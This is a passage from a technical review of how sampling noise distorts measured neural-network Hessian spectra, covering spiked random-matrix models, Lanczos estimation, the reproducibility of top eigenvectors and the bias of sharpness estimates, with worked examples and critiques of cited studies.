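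In a matrix of finite size, a few noise eigenvalues also fall slightly above 2s. Granziol and Baskerville note that the region they occupy is much narrower than the bulk. Its width is roughly s divided by P^(2/3). A true eigenvalue ν slightly above the threshold s appears only (ν − s)²/ν past the edge at 2s. It must therefore exceed the threshold by about 1% to stand out from the noise when P is a million, and by about 10% when P is a thousand.

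### Matrices built from gradients

The GGN and the Fisher matrix, another common substitute for the Hessian, are averages of products ggᵀ, where g is a gradient for one example. Such an average never has negative eigenvalues, so noise that is symmetric around zero describes it poorly. The spiked covariance model suits it better. Here the gradients are random vectors with variance 1 in every direction except one, where the variance is ν. Write γ for P/n. When P and n are both large, the standard results are:

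- The noise eigenvalues lie between (1 − √γ)² and (1 + √γ)². If P exceeds n, another P − n eigenvalues are zero.
- The spike is detectable if ν > 1 + √γ.
- It appears at ν + γν/(ν − 1).
- The overlap is [1 − γ/(ν − 1)²] / [1 + γ/(ν − 1)].

With a million weights and 10,000 examples, γ = 100. The noise eigenvalues then reach 121, and a true spike of 20 appears as a visible outlier at about 125. But the squared overlap between the estimated eigenvector and the true direction is only 0.12, so the true curvature along the estimated eigenvector is about 3.2, compared with 125 in the batch.

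These numbers are so large because there are far fewer examples than weights. Each gradient has a squared length of about a million, and gradients of different examples are nearly perpendicular, so each of the 10,000 examples adds its own direction with an eigenvalue of about 1,000,000/10,000 = 100. The true background eigenvalues are all 1, but the estimated ones are 990,000 zeros and a cluster of 10,000 between 81 and 121.

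The same example shows how much the independence assumption matters. The off-diagonal entries of ggᵀ have a standard deviation of 1 in the background, so we would set s = 10 in the spiked Wigner formulas.

| Quantity | If the entries were independent | Spiked covariance model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Detection threshold | 11 | 11 |
| Noise edge | 21 | 121 |
| Estimated eigenvalue | 25 | 125 |
| Overlap | 0.72 | 0.12 |

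The threshold is the same in both models, but the dependence between entries raises the noise edge and the outlier by 100 and makes the overlap about six times smaller. A researcher who correctly estimated the noise in each entry but assumed the entries were independent would trust this eigenvector far too much.

Granziol and Baskerville write that outliers "represent underlying structure from the data". In both models, every outlier well beyond the noise edge comes from a real spike, but the estimated eigenvector can still have little overlap with the spike's true direction. In this case, raising the overlap from 0.12 to 0.9 would take about 500,000 examples, 50 times as many as it took to make the outlier visible.

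### Negative eigenvalues without negative curvature

Sampling noise can make a loss appear to curve downwards when it doesn't. In the spiked Wigner model, if H has a few positive eigenvalues and the rest are zero, about half of the estimated eigenvalues are negative and the lowest is near −2s. *Curvature is Key* derives this limit.

Sampling noise can produce a false direction of negative curvature even in a dataset of two examples. Suppose their Hessians are diagonal, with entries (3, −1) and (−1, 3). The average Hessian has eigenvalues 1 and 1, so the full loss has no negative curvature, but the Hessian of a batch containing only one example has an eigenvalue of −1.

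A batch Hessian can have spurious negative curvature only if the loss on some individual examples curves downwards, because an average of Hessians without negative eigenvalues has none either. If the loss is convex in the network's outputs, the GGN has no negative eigenvalues, so the negative curvature must come from the term of the Hessian that the GGN omits.

In *Hessian Surgery*, Vigna and Bontemps (2026) report a negative eigenvalue that may come from sampling noise. They adjust an image classifier by moving its weights along outlier eigenvectors, which they find by running ten Lanczos steps on 128 images. For a network with 23.6 million weights, eight eigenvalues ranged from 829 down to 20.5, the ninth was about zero, and the tenth was −1.1. They attribute the negative value to noise from the small batch, which can make the estimate of a near-zero eigenvalue slightly positive or negative.

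The negative eigenvalue from the batch of 128 images could plausibly come from sampling noise, but the value alone can't confirm this. Apart from rounding, every value that the Lanczos algorithm returns is the curvature of the batch loss along some vector, so the loss on those 128 images did curve downwards along one direction. Measuring the curvature along the same vector on new batches could help show whether the loss on all 50,000 training images also curves downwards there. If the negative value came from noise, the new measurements should average close to zero.

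Trained networks also have negative eigenvalues that don't come from sampling. Sagun and colleagues found some late in training that were orders of magnitude smaller than the large positive ones, and took them as a sign that training hadn't reached a minimum. *How noise affects the Hessian spectrum in overparameterized neural networks* (2019) links negative eigenvalues more specifically to the training loss. In a network with 6,220 weights trained on 500 images of handwritten digits, their sum grew linearly with the loss. There is little need to subsample so few images, and the leftover term would produce this pattern because it shrinks as the network fits its examples.

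Increasing the batch size helps to show whether a negative eigenvalue comes from sampling noise or from the training-set Hessian. In the spiked Wigner model, the negative edge of the noise spectrum moves towards zero as 1/√n, where n is the batch size, while a negative eigenvalue of the training-set Hessian remains.

Even when negative curvature is real, the loss may not keep falling far in that direction. *Negative eigenvalues of the Hessian in deep neural networks* fitted a parabola to the loss along each eigenvector, over distances of up to 0.1 and up to 1 from the current weights. The fitted curvature was always higher than the Hessian's eigenvalue, and the difference was largest in directions with negative eigenvalues.

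Dismissing negative eigenvalues as noise can discard the most informative direction. Maillard, Bonnaire and Biroli (2026), in *Topological Exploration of High-Dimensional Empirical Risk Landscapes*, studied phase retrieval, the problem of recovering an unknown vector from measurements that have lost their signs. Gradient descent can get stuck at points far from the answer. With enough data, the Hessian at such a point develops a negative outlier eigenvalue whose eigenvector is aligned with the unknown vector, so the loss curves downward towards the answer. In simulations with 512 unknowns, Maillard and colleagues found that the success of gradient descent from an uninformed start closely followed the predicted threshold for this outlier. They had to modify the simulations to avoid strong finite-size effects, so formulas for infinitely large matrices can be misleading at moderate sizes.

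### Do the assumptions hold for neural networks?

The spiked Wigner formulas require that the noise entries be nearly independent, with similar variances and few extreme values, and that the true Hessian have a fixed number of nonzero eigenvalues. Granziol and Baskerville prove that the noise has a semicircular spectrum under somewhat weaker conditions, which allow limited dependence between entries. But they point out that a semicircular spectrum isn't enough to prove the overlap formula, so for that step they assume the noise is a Wigner matrix. Their argument depends only on the general principle that sharp directions survive noise better than flat ones, which is much safer to rely on than the formulas' exact values.

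Rare examples with extreme curvature violate the assumption of light tails. Suppose the loss on one training example has a curvature of 1,000 along some direction u, and the loss on the other 49,999 has none. This example contributes 0.02 to the curvature of the training-set Hessian along u. In a batch of 100, it contributes 10, and the batch Hessian has an outlier along u that could be far above the noise edge. Most other batches would have no such outlier. Someone using the spiked Wigner model would interpret the outlier as a real eigenvalue of about 10, because the model excludes the possibility that a single example could have such an effect.

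Granziol and Baskerville try to exclude extreme entries by assuming a limit on how fast the gradient can change, which bounds each noise entry by a constant times √P. But the condition for a semicircle concerns entries above any fixed multiple of √P, however small, so the bound alone doesn't guarantee it. They also rely on averages over many examples approaching a normal distribution, but this helps little if a few examples dominate.

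Baskerville, Granziol and Keating (2021), in *Appearance of random matrix theory in deep learning*, found that the local statistics of Hessian eigenvalues agree with those of a random symmetric matrix with Gaussian entries, across several networks and datasets. But many kinds of random matrix have the same local statistics and very different overall spectra, so this agreement is weak evidence that the overall spectrum is a semicircle. Bulks measured in real networks generally don't have that shape.

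Baskerville, Keating and colleagues (2022), in *Universal characteristics of deep neural network loss surfaces from random matrix theory*, therefore drop the semicircle and the independent entries. They also let a small fraction of the true Hessian's bulk eigenvalues differ from zero. In place of independence, they assume that the noise eigenvectors are delocalised, meaning that each behaves like a random direction with no preference for any particular one. Large outliers then appear at approximately

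ν + am + a²k(1/ν + c/ν²),

where a is a noise scale that falls with the batch size, m and k are the mean and variance of the noise eigenvalues at a = 1, and c measures how far the true Hessian is from having only a few nonzero eigenvalues. With m and c equal to zero, this is the earlier formula, with a²k in place of s². A nonzero m shifts all the outliers by the same amount.

Eigenvalue inflation therefore doesn't require the noise to have a semicircular spectrum. The rule that halving the detectable eigenvalue takes four times the examples is less certain, because it assumes a ∝ 1/√n. When Baskerville and colleagues fitted their formula to image classifiers, the best exponent was generally not 1/2. The spiked covariance model suggests one possible reason: its noise edge lies 2√γ + γ above the background, and the second term falls as 1/n rather than 1/√n.

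Their version still requires a noise spectrum of limited width and a fixed number of outliers. A fixed number is plausible for an image classifier with ten classes, but less so for a language model that chooses among tens of thousands of tokens. They also assume delocalisation without proving it for networks. That assumption is doubtful for a GGN because its sampling errors tend to be largest along the leading eigenvectors, which are the directions one wants to find.

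Some theories derive the spectrum from a model of the data instead of assuming a noise matrix. Maillard and colleagues do this for phase retrieval. *Phase Transitions for Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) does it for a network during training and traces the bulk to the leftover term of the Hessian. Outliers are expected to emerge from this bulk as the network moves from easy directions to harder ones. The bulk in these theories is part of the training-set Hessian, so a larger batch can't remove it.

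The detection threshold can also make gradual learning look sudden. Suppose a true eigenvalue grows steadily from 0.5 to 2 while s = 1. The top estimated eigenvalue stays at 2 until the true one reaches 1, and then an outlier separates from the noise. With four times as many examples, the outlier would begin to separate when the true eigenvalue is 0.5. So the time at which a direction appears in a series of batch spectra depends partly on the batch size.

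### Effective dimension

Both spiked models spread the noise evenly over all P directions, but in a real network most directions may contribute very little. Suppose the gradients in the earlier million-weight example vary in only 10,000 directions and are zero in the rest, with the number of examples and the size of the spike unchanged. The empty directions add no noise, so the formulas apply with 10,000 in place of P, and γ falls from 100 to 1. The noise edge drops from 121 to 4, and the spike of 20 appears at 21 with an overlap of 0.95.

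Researchers call the number that replaces P an effective dimension. One common choice is the sum of the background eigenvalues divided by the largest of them, which gives 10,000 here. If the background decays gradually, no single number reproduces the whole noise spectrum, but the sum is still useful. Call it T. For a spike well above the threshold, and a background spread over many more directions than there are examples, the overlap in a gradient-based matrix is approximately

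ν / (ν + T/n).

P doesn't appear in this expression. Doubling the number of weights while halving the background variance in each direction leaves T unchanged, so the overlap stays about the same.

The noise model of Baskerville and colleagues allows for this, since its noise matrix can have a large share of eigenvalues at exactly zero. *Spectral Edge Dynamics* (2026) studies a different matrix, which has only 10 to 30 columns. Its detection threshold falls as the model grows, because the threshold is proportional to the noise per weight times P^(1/4), and the noise per weight shrinks as 1/√P. Every eigenvalue lies at least ten times above the threshold. This result doesn't transfer directly to the Hessian, which has P columns, but σ can shrink with model size there too. If the Frobenius norm of each example's Hessian stays constant as P grows, σ falls as 1/P and s = σ√(P/n) falls as 1/√P.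 Combining a σ measured on a small model with the parameter count of a large one could then overestimate the noise level by orders of magnitude.

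## Do measured Hessian spectra and top directions reproduce?

The spiked models predict how noise distorts a spectrum, but their assumptions hold only partly in neural networks. Researchers can also test reproducibility directly by repeating a measurement on different examples, later in training, or on a separately trained network. In these tests, the subspace spanned by the leading eigenvectors often reproduces even when the individual eigenvectors don't.

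### Computing a spectrum without storing the matrix

Software can compute the product Hv for any vector v without forming H. It takes the gradient of the loss, multiplies it by v to get a single number, and differentiates that number again:

Hv = ∇(∇L · v).

The two-weight loss from earlier has the gradient (5w₁ + 4w₂, 4w₁ + 5w₂). With v = (1, −1), the product ∇L · v is w₁ − w₂, and its gradient is (1, −1), which equals Hv. Computing Hv this way takes about as much memory as computing an ordinary gradient. On ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23.6 million weights, Vigna and Bontemps computed each product for 128 images in about six seconds without a graphics card.

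The Lanczos algorithm turns a series of these products into estimates of eigenvalues and eigenvectors:

1. Start from a random vector q₁ of length 1.
2. Multiply the latest vector by H, subtract the parts that lie along the earlier vectors, and rescale what remains to length 1. This gives the next vector.
3. After m products, form the m × m matrix with entries qᵢᵀHqⱼ. It describes the curvature of the loss within the subspace spanned by q₁ to qₘ.
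4. Compute the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this small matrix. Its eigenvalues, called Ritz values, are estimates of eigenvalues of H. Its eigenvectors give the proportions in which to combine q₁ to qₘ into Ritz vectors, the estimated eigenvectors.

In the two-weight example, one step from (1, 0) gives a single Ritz value of 5, the average of the true eigenvalues, 9 and 1. After two steps the subspace includes every direction, so the Ritz values are exactly 9 and 1.

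The computation never gets that far on a large network, but it finds the outliers early. Suppose one eigenvalue is 100 and a million others are 0.01. A random starting vector has a squared overlap of about 10⁻⁶ with the top eigenvector. Multiplying by the Hessian once stretches the component along that eigenvector ten thousand times more than the rest, which raises the squared overlap to about 0.99. Outliers that lie close together take more steps to separate, and bulk eigenvalues take impractically many.

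Taking too few steps makes large eigenvalues look too small, because the min-max principle implies that, apart from rounding error, the k-th largest Ritz value never exceeds the k-th largest eigenvalue of the matrix being measured. Sampling noise, by contrast, makes large eigenvalues look too large. Baskerville and colleagues warn that m steps can't give good estimates of all the top m eigenvalues. In practice, far fewer than m are accurate.

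The same procedure can estimate the density of the whole spectrum. It weights each Ritz value by the overlap between the corresponding Ritz vector and the starting vector. If the starting vector is random, this weight approximates the share of eigenvalues near that Ritz value. The estimate is a set of m spikes, so it has little detail within the bulk.

Granziol and colleagues found that this can produce a false change in the spectrum. They ran the algorithm for 100 steps on two image classifiers and used the weight of the Ritz value closest to zero to estimate how many eigenvalues were zero. At several points in training the estimate dropped sharply, as if many flat directions had become curved. More likely, the algorithm had split the mass near zero between two Ritz values. Adding the weights of the two Ritz values closest to zero gave a much higher share of zeros.

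### Different batches

Granziol and colleagues also followed the top eigenvalue of VGG-16, an image classifier with 15 million weights, while it trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. They compared the average top eigenvalue over ten batches of 128 images with the value for the full training set. The batches gave larger eigenvalues, as the spiked models predict, and the difference grew late in training, when the Hessian varied most between examples. Predictions from the measured variance were within one standard deviation of the batch results, but this is a loose test because the batches differed so much. Granziol and colleagues expect the theory to be off by around 30% at this batch size.

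Baskerville and colleagues ran a stricter test by checking how the outliers change with batch size. They measured the five largest eigenvalues for ten random batches at each of several sizes, and repeated this throughout the training of three networks. They fitted their outlier formula to the averages. At each point in training, the formula had nine adjustable parameters: five true eigenvalues, two constants describing the noise, one constant for how far the true Hessian is from having only a few nonzero eigenvalues, and the exponent that sets how fast the noise falls with batch size.

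| Network | Before training | During training | End of training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| WideResNet on CIFAR-100 | excellent fit | reasonable | good |
| VGG-16 on CIFAR-100 | excellent fit | reasonable, then worsening | almost complete failure |
| Small fully connected network on handwritten digits | excellent fit | poor after one pass through the data | poor |

With so many adjustable numbers, a good fit is only moderate support for the theory, but a failure is strong evidence that some assumption is wrong. Baskerville and colleagues suggest that the formula works best for networks with smoother loss surfaces, but they didn't test this explanation separately. The two VGG-16 results are compatible, since a prediction can be within the scatter at a batch size of 128 and still give the wrong trend across batch sizes. The wrong trend means that one can't safely extrapolate a trained network's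 eigenvalues from small batches to the full training set.

Vigna and Bontemps compared eigenvectors as well as eigenvalues for their ResNet-50, which classifies CIFAR-10 images into ten classes. They estimated the nine leading eigenvectors of its Hessian from 64, 128 and 256 images, and compared them with an estimate from 512 images.

| Images | Top eigenvalue | Sum of the top nine | Mean cosine, single eigenvectors | Mean principal angle, top nine |
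| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 897 | 2,164 | 0.52 | 34.7° |
| 128 | 640 | 1,920 | 0.64 | 24.2° |
| 256 | 463 | 1,677 | 0.80 | 14.3° |
| 512 | 522 | 1,667 | reference | reference |

The top eigenvalue nearly halved as the batch grew from 64 to 256 images. It also varied between runs at the same batch size, with three runs on 128 images giving 556, 640 and 829. The sum of the nine eigenvalues was steadier. At 256 images it was within 1% of the reference, while the top eigenvalue was 11% too low.

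The matched cosines overstate how well single eigenvectors reproduce. Vigna and Bontemps matched each eigenvector with a similar one in the reference, because eigenvectors with similar eigenvalues can swap places in the ranking. Without matching, the mean cosine at 64 images was 0.29. Two randomly rotated sets of nine perpendicular vectors in the same nine-dimensional subspace would have a mean absolute cosine of 0.27, and matching them would raise this to roughly 0.5. The result at 64 images is therefore little evidence that individual eigenvectors reproduce. At 256 images, the matched cosine of 0.80 is clearly better than a random rotation would give, but it still corresponds to an overlap of only about 0.64.

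The subspaces agreed better, though not perfectly. At 256 images, the mean principal angle for the top nine eigenvectors was 14.3°, but the largest was 44.4°, so at least one direction in the subspace was badly wrong. Vigna and Bontemps attribute this to the weakest outliers, which are close to the bulk, and describe the top three eigenvectors as the most stable group. Their own measurements don't support that ranking. At both 128 and 256 images, the top six had smaller mean and maximum angles than the top three:

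| Images | Top three: mean / maximum | Top six: mean / maximum | Top nine: mean / maximum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 33.0° / 59.4° | 38.7° / 88.1° | 34.7° / 76.9° |
| 128 | 23.1° / 42.6° | 20.6° / 34.6° | 24.2° / 58.9° |
| 256 | 18.3° / 35.5° | 12.7° / 23.7° | 14.3° / 44.4° |

The eigengap doesn't explain why the top six did better than the top three. In the 512-image estimate, the gap after the third eigenvalue is 86 and the gap after the sixth is 21, so the top three should be the more stable group. A single series of batches may be too little data to rank the two groups.

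### Two weaknesses of the batch test

The first weakness is that the smaller sets of images were subsets of the 512 in the reference, so half of the reference images were also used in the 256-image estimate. With independent examples, the variance of the difference between the two Hessians is proportional to 1/256 − 1/512. If the reference had used 512 separate images, the variance would have been proportional to 1/256 + 1/512, which is three times as large.

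The shared images also exaggerate how quickly the estimates improve. Going from 64 to 256 images reduces the variance of the difference sevenfold in the nested comparison, but only threefold in a comparison with separate images. In the nested comparison, agreement would become perfect at 512 images however poor the estimate was.

The second weakness is that only ten Lanczos steps were used to compute nine eigenvectors. Vigna and Bontemps argue that ten steps are enough because the outliers are far above the bulk. This would be exactly right if the bulk eigenvalues were all equal, because the matrix would then have ten distinct eigenvalues and Lanczos would find them all in ten steps. Every vector Lanczos can reach in ten steps has the form p(H)q₁, where p is a polynomial of degree at most nine. Isolating one outlier requires p to be zero at the other eight, which leaves one zero to cancel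 the whole bulk. If the bulk is spread out, one zero can't cancel it completely, and what remains can contaminate the computed eigenvectors, especially those of the weaker outliers.

Two results from the same network suggest that this matters. The main analysis, on 128 images, gave the near-zero ninth eigenvalue mentioned earlier, which Vigna and Bontemps interpret as a borderline direction. The stability test also used 128 images, but its ninth value was 55.8. Ritz values can only be too low, so that batch's Hessian had at least nine eigenvalues of 55.8 or more. The near-zero value may come from a different batch or from a Lanczos run that stopped too soon, so it isn't evidence that the network has only eight outliers.

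The stability test also reused one starting vector for all four sample sizes. Any leftover trace of that vector would appear in all four estimates and make them look more alike. Fresh starting vectors and more steps would separate solver error from sampling error. Another check on each Ritz pair is to compute the length of Hx − λx, where x is the Ritz vector and λ is its Ritz value. H must have an eigenvalue within that distance of λ.

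These errors matter more for interpreting individual eigenvectors, such as the fourth, than for the method Vigna and Bontemps were testing. Their method searches for the best combination of all nine directions, so rotations within the subspace make little difference, and it recomputes the eigenvectors after every adjustment.

### Different points in training

Liao and Kyrillidis (2026), in *Understanding the Subspace Stabilization of the Hessian and Gradient Covariance Matrix*, re-examined the finding of Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer that the top subspace changes little after early training. They point out that the overlap between subspaces at consecutive checkpoints, measured as the average squared cosine of the principal angles, can be close to 1 even if the subspace is very sensitive to the weights. This happens when the weights barely move between checkpoints, because the Hessian then barely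 changes, so a small enough learning rate would make almost any subspace look stable.

They therefore divide the change in the subspace by the distance the weights moved:

instability = √(1 − overlap) / ‖w′ − w‖,

where w and w′ are the weights at the two checkpoints. An overlap of 0.99 gives an instability of 0.01 if the weights moved a distance of 10, but 1 if they moved a distance of 0.1. This measure has the opposite flaw, since its numerator can't exceed 1 and a very large move makes it small automatically. Liao and Kyrillidis call a subspace stable only if the overlap is high and the instability is low.

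The experiments trained three small networks on ten-class image datasets, with four runs of each, and tracked the subspaces spanned by the top 5, 9, 10, 15 and 20 eigenvectors. In a fully connected network and a network with two convolutional layers, nearly all these subspaces had overlaps close to 1. Only the top-nine subspace, whose dimension is one less than the number of classes, also had consistently low instability. A smaller subspace can change when eigenvectors rotate within the top nine, while a larger one includes unstable directions from the bulk. This agrees with eigengap theory and means that the apparent stability of the other subspaces came largely from small steps.

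The third network was a convolutional network with batch normalisation, which rescales its internal signals using the mean and variance of each batch. Its consecutive overlaps were also close to 1, but no group of eigenvectors was stable once Liao and Kyrillidis accounted for the distance moved. Its spectrum had no clear gap between outliers and bulk.

A high overlap between neighbouring checkpoints wouldn't rule out a complete change over a whole training run. An overlap of 0.99 for a single direction corresponds to a turn of about 6°. If the direction kept turning the same way, it would be perpendicular to its starting point after 16 checkpoints.

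Liao and Kyrillidis also identified what the stable subspace contains. For each class, they averaged the gradients of its examples and subtracted the average over all examples. The resulting ten vectors span at most nine dimensions, because they sum to zero when weighted by class size. In the two networks with a stable top subspace, they spanned almost exactly the same space as the top nine Hessian eigenvectors. In the network with batch normalisation, the overlap was only about 0.6.

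This helps to explain why the top subspace is stable. They proved an upper bound on how fast the space of class gradients can turn when training takes infinitely small steps. The bound is low when the class gradients are long and point in clearly different directions, and when the Hessian has little curvature outside their span. A large gap between the outlier and bulk eigenvalues thus keeps the subspace steady as the weights change, and also protects it from sampling noise. But the evidence comes from networks with a few convolutional or fully connected layers, trained on at most 10,000 images, so it doesn't establish that the top subspace is stable in large models.

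### Separate training runs

Two networks trained from different random starting weights usually have almost perpendicular weight vectors. Their hidden neurons also have no natural correspondence, since the neuron that detects an edge in one network may be in a different position in the other. We would therefore not expect their Hessian eigenvectors to agree.

In *Dissecting Hessian*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2020) found that some top directions do reproduce, at least within single layers. They trained five copies each of ten image classifiers and computed the Hessian of one layer at a time, leaving out curvature between layers. They measured the overlap between the top k eigenvectors of every pair of copies. The overlap was high and peaked when k was about the number of outputs of the layer, for example near k = 120 for a layer with 120 outputs.

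The explanation lies in the inputs to each layer and has little to do with what the networks learned. For a single example, the Hessian of a layer's weights is exactly M ⊗ xxᵀ, where x is the layer's input, M is the Hessian with respect to the layer's outputs, and ⊗ is the Kronecker product. Wu and colleagues approximate the average over examples by averaging M and xxᵀ separately, as K-FAC does. In most layers the inputs can't be negative, because the preceding layer sets negative values to zero. Their mean is then large compared with their variation, so the average of xxᵀ has one dominant eigenvector, which points along the mean input. In the fully connected layers they tested, the overlap between this eigenvector and the mean input was 0.997 on average.

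Each leading eigenvector of the layer therefore combines a direction in output space with the mean input. The output directions differ between runs, but once k equals the number of outputs, they span the whole output space. The overlap between the two networks' top-k subspaces then depends only on the overlap between their mean inputs.

That overlap can be high even if the networks have learned nothing similar. Two long vectors whose entries are independent random numbers between 0 and 1 have a cosine of about 0.75, which gives an overlap of 0.56. In a network's first layer, the mean input is the average training image, which is the same in every run. The runs do agree, but mostly because the inputs are positive, so their agreement doesn't show that separately trained networks share individual eigenvectors with the same meaning.

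Wu and colleagues found the effect weaker in the early layers of deep networks and in networks with batch normalisation, which removes the large mean. Their result concerns single layers, so it doesn't establish that the top eigenvectors of the full Hessian agree between runs.

### Larger models and the chance level

Lanczos takes a lot of computing resources when a researcher wants hundreds of eigenvectors. For a network with 11 million weights, storing a thousand eigenvectors in 32-bit numbers takes 44 gigabytes. In *Connecting Parameter Magnitudes and Hessian Eigenspaces at Scale using Sketched Methods*, Fernandez, Schneider and colleagues (2025) computed more than a thousand eigenvectors for a network of that size trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. Their sketching method multiplies the Hessian by many random vectors. The leading eigenvectors dominate the resulting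 products, so a much smaller matrix built from those products is enough to approximate the leading eigenvectors.

Fernandez and colleagues compared the top k eigenvectors with the k weights of largest magnitude, treating each weight as a separate direction. Two random k-dimensional subspaces of a P-dimensional space have an expected overlap of k/P. The measured overlap was always above this chance level, by a factor of up to about 1,000. On a network with 7,030 weights, where they could compute the eigenvectors exactly, the sketched method gave nearly the same overlap as the exact eigenvectors. This supports the method's accuracy for that comparison. They didn't compare repeated estimates of the same eigenvectors, so the results don't show whether each eigenvector is reproducible at scale.

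Their result also shows that in a large network an overlap can be far above chance and still be small. With k = 1,000 and 11 million weights, the chance level is about 0.00009, so an overlap a thousand times higher is only 0.09. The list of largest weights contains no information from the Hessian, yet its overlap was up to a thousand times the chance level. Two noisy estimates of an eigenspace could likewise overlap far more than chance merely because both favour the same layers or the same large weights. A more demanding baseline would be random subspaces with the same distribution across layers and weight sizes as the eigenspace.

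### Which parts of the spectrum reproduce

The measurements support different degrees of confidence for different parts of the spectrum:

| Quantity | Evidence of reproducibility | Main conditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of outliers | fairly good in small and medium image classifiers | real labels, a visible gap and enough Lanczos steps |
| Size of the top eigenvalue | poor with 128 images or fewer | larger batches and repeated sampling |
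| Leading subspace | moderate across batches, good over time in two small networks | a cut at the gap, usually after one fewer eigenvector than there are classes |
| Single leading eigenvectors | poor with 64 images, moderate with 256 | an eigenvalue well separated from its neighbours |
| Single bulk eigenvectors | no direct evidence | gaps are probably too small |

The number of outliers depends on the data as well as the network. Wu and colleagues examined the curvature of the loss with respect to a layer's outputs, which determines most of the layer's top eigenvalues. They found a gap in the eigenvalues at around the number of classes before training and after training on correct labels, but not after training on random labels. An outlier count from one classifier therefore may not hold for another with the same architecture.

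The bulk also broadened when Granziol and colleagues computed the Hessian on 128 images instead of the full training set, so bulk spectra are comparable only at the same sample size.

Vigna and Bontemps also tested the directions outside their top nine eigenvectors by moving the weights 20 steps along a direction perpendicular to all nine. The loss changed by less than 0.001, and the accuracy for each class by at most 0.2 percentage points. This suggests that a typical bulk direction has little effect on the network's behaviour. But they tried only one path through a space of 23.6 million dimensions, so a few bulk directions could still have a large effect, and a sample of a few hundred images would be unlikely to identify them.

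## Can sharpness identify a basin when curvature is estimated from samples?

The largest eigenvalue is a standard measure of sharpness, but on small batches it was one of the least reproducible parts of the spectrum. The trace is less sensitive to sampling noise. Even an exact measurement of sharpness can't identify a basin by itself, because networks in the same low-loss valley can compute the same function but differ greatly in sharpness.

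### Bias and variance of the estimators

Let H be the training-set Hessian and H_B the Hessian of a random batch of B examples, so that H_B averages to H. The largest eigenvalue of H_B is, on average, at least that of H, which is the upward bias mentioned earlier. To prove this, let v be the top unit eigenvector of H. On every batch, the largest eigenvalue of H_B is at least vᵀH_Bv, and vᵀH_Bv averages to the largest eigenvalue of H. The result also follows from Jensen's inequality, because the largest eigenvalue is a convex function of the matrix.

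Estimating the Hessian from small batches biases its largest eigenvalue upward but does not bias its trace. *Edge of Stochastic Stability* (Andreyev and Beneventano, 2024) describes a network, trained on two examples, that shows the difference. Each example's Hessian has one nonzero eigenvalue, and the two eigenvectors are perpendicular. If both eigenvalues are 2, the full Hessian, which averages the two, has a largest eigenvalue of 1 and a trace of 2. A batch containing only one of the examples has a largest eigenvalue of 2 and the same trace. With ten such examples in ten perpendicular directions, batches of one would overestimate the largest eigenvalue tenfold and still give the right trace on average.

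Sharpness measures that perturb the weights follow the same pattern. The sample estimate of the average rise in loss after random weight changes is unbiased, but the estimate of the worst rise within a fixed distance is too high on average.

Computing the trace exactly would take one Hessian-vector product per weight. Hutchinson's method estimates it from a few random vectors instead. If the entries of z are independent random signs, zᵀHz averages to the trace, because the off-diagonal terms cancel on average. The variance for one vector is

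2 Σᵢ≠ⱼ Hᵢⱼ² with random signs, or 2 Σᵢ νᵢ² with Gaussian entries,

and averaging over m vectors divides it by m. In the two-weight example, random signs give 18 or 2 with equal chance. Their mean is 10, the correct trace, and their variance is 64.

This error is small in large networks. The earlier example with ten eigenvalues of 10 and ten million of 0.001 has a trace of 10,100. An estimate from a single Gaussian vector would have a standard deviation of about 45, or 0.4% of the trace.

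The choice of examples usually matters more than the choice of random vectors. If the traces of individual examples have a standard deviation as large as their mean, a batch of 100 gives an error of about 10%. Using more random vectors does not reduce this error, so adding examples is a better use of computation. *A simple connection from loss flatness to compressed neural representations* (Chen, Recanatesi and Shea-Brown, 2023) uses the fact that, for squared loss, the trace equals the average squared length of the output gradients when a network fits its training data perfectly. If the network has a single output, software can compute the squared length for each example without random vectors.

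### How the bias shrinks with batch size

Andreyev and Beneventano measured the gap between the average largest eigenvalue of batch Hessians and the largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian. Their main network had two hidden layers of 512 neurons and was trained to classify about 8,000 CIFAR-10 images. With the weights held fixed, the gap was roughly inversely proportional to batch size. This also held before training and in a convolutional network. For batches of more than 1,000 images, the gap fell slightly faster, possibly in part because it must reach zero once the batch contains every image.

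Their theoretical bound has one term that shrinks as 1/B and another that shrinks as 1/√B, so for large batches it allows a decline slower than 1/B. But the bound limits the size of the whole error matrix, and an eigenvalue well above the noise moves by much less. In the spiked Wigner model, such an eigenvalue rises by s²/ν, which is proportional to 1/B.

If the gap between the largest eigenvalue's average over batches and its full-batch value shrinks as 1/B, where B is the batch size, two batch sizes are enough to estimate the full-batch value. Suppose the largest eigenvalue averages 560 on batches of 100 and 530 on batches of 200. Doubling the batch size halves the gap, so the remaining gap is 30 and the full-batch value is about 500. A third batch size is needed to check the 1/B rule, since Baskerville and colleagues found that, for a trained VGG-16, the trend across batch sizes didn't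 fit their formula.

The rule can also fail when each batch size comes from a different training run. Andreyev and Beneventano trained networks with different batch sizes and measured each network's gap at the end of training, using the batch size it was trained with. The gap scaled as about 1/B^0.7 for batches of 10 to 100 and as 1/B for batches of 100 to 1,000. Below 10, it barely depended on the batch size.

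Batch size has this effect because it changes which weights training reaches. Gradient descent with learning rate η multiplies the distance from a minimum along a Hessian eigenvector with eigenvalue ν by 1 − ην at each step, so it diverges if ν exceeds 2/η. When each step uses all the data, the largest eigenvalue typically rises during training to near this limit. Andreyev and Beneventano found that with small batches, the curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's own gradient, averaged over batches, settles at 2/η instead. The largest eigenvalue of the full Hessian settles below 2/η, and it settles lower when batches are smaller.

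Comparisons between networks can mislead when sharpness is measured on batches of the size each network was trained with. With η = 0.004, the limit 2/η is 500. The average largest eigenvalue of the batch Hessians settled between 2/η and 4/η, so each network would score between 500 and 1,000 on such batches. A researcher using these scores could miss that the networks trained with small batches are flatter. Measuring every network on the same large set of examples avoids this problem. The experiments covered only image classifiers, so the exact behaviour may differ in language models.

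### The same function with different sharpness

A second problem, which more data can't fix, is that one can change the sharpness of many networks without changing what they compute, as Dinh, Pascanu and colleagues (2017) showed in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets*.

Consider a network with two weights that outputs w₂ · max(0, w₁x). The function max(0, ·), known as ReLU, replaces negative values with zero. If w₁ is positive, multiplying it by a positive number α and dividing w₂ by α leaves every output unchanged. Suppose the only training example is x = 1 with target 1, so the loss is ½(w₁w₂ − 1)². The loss is zero wherever w₁w₂ = 1, and at those points the Hessian has rows

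(w₂², 1) and (1, w₁²).

Its eigenvalues are 0 and w₁² + w₂², so its largest eigenvalue and its trace are the same.

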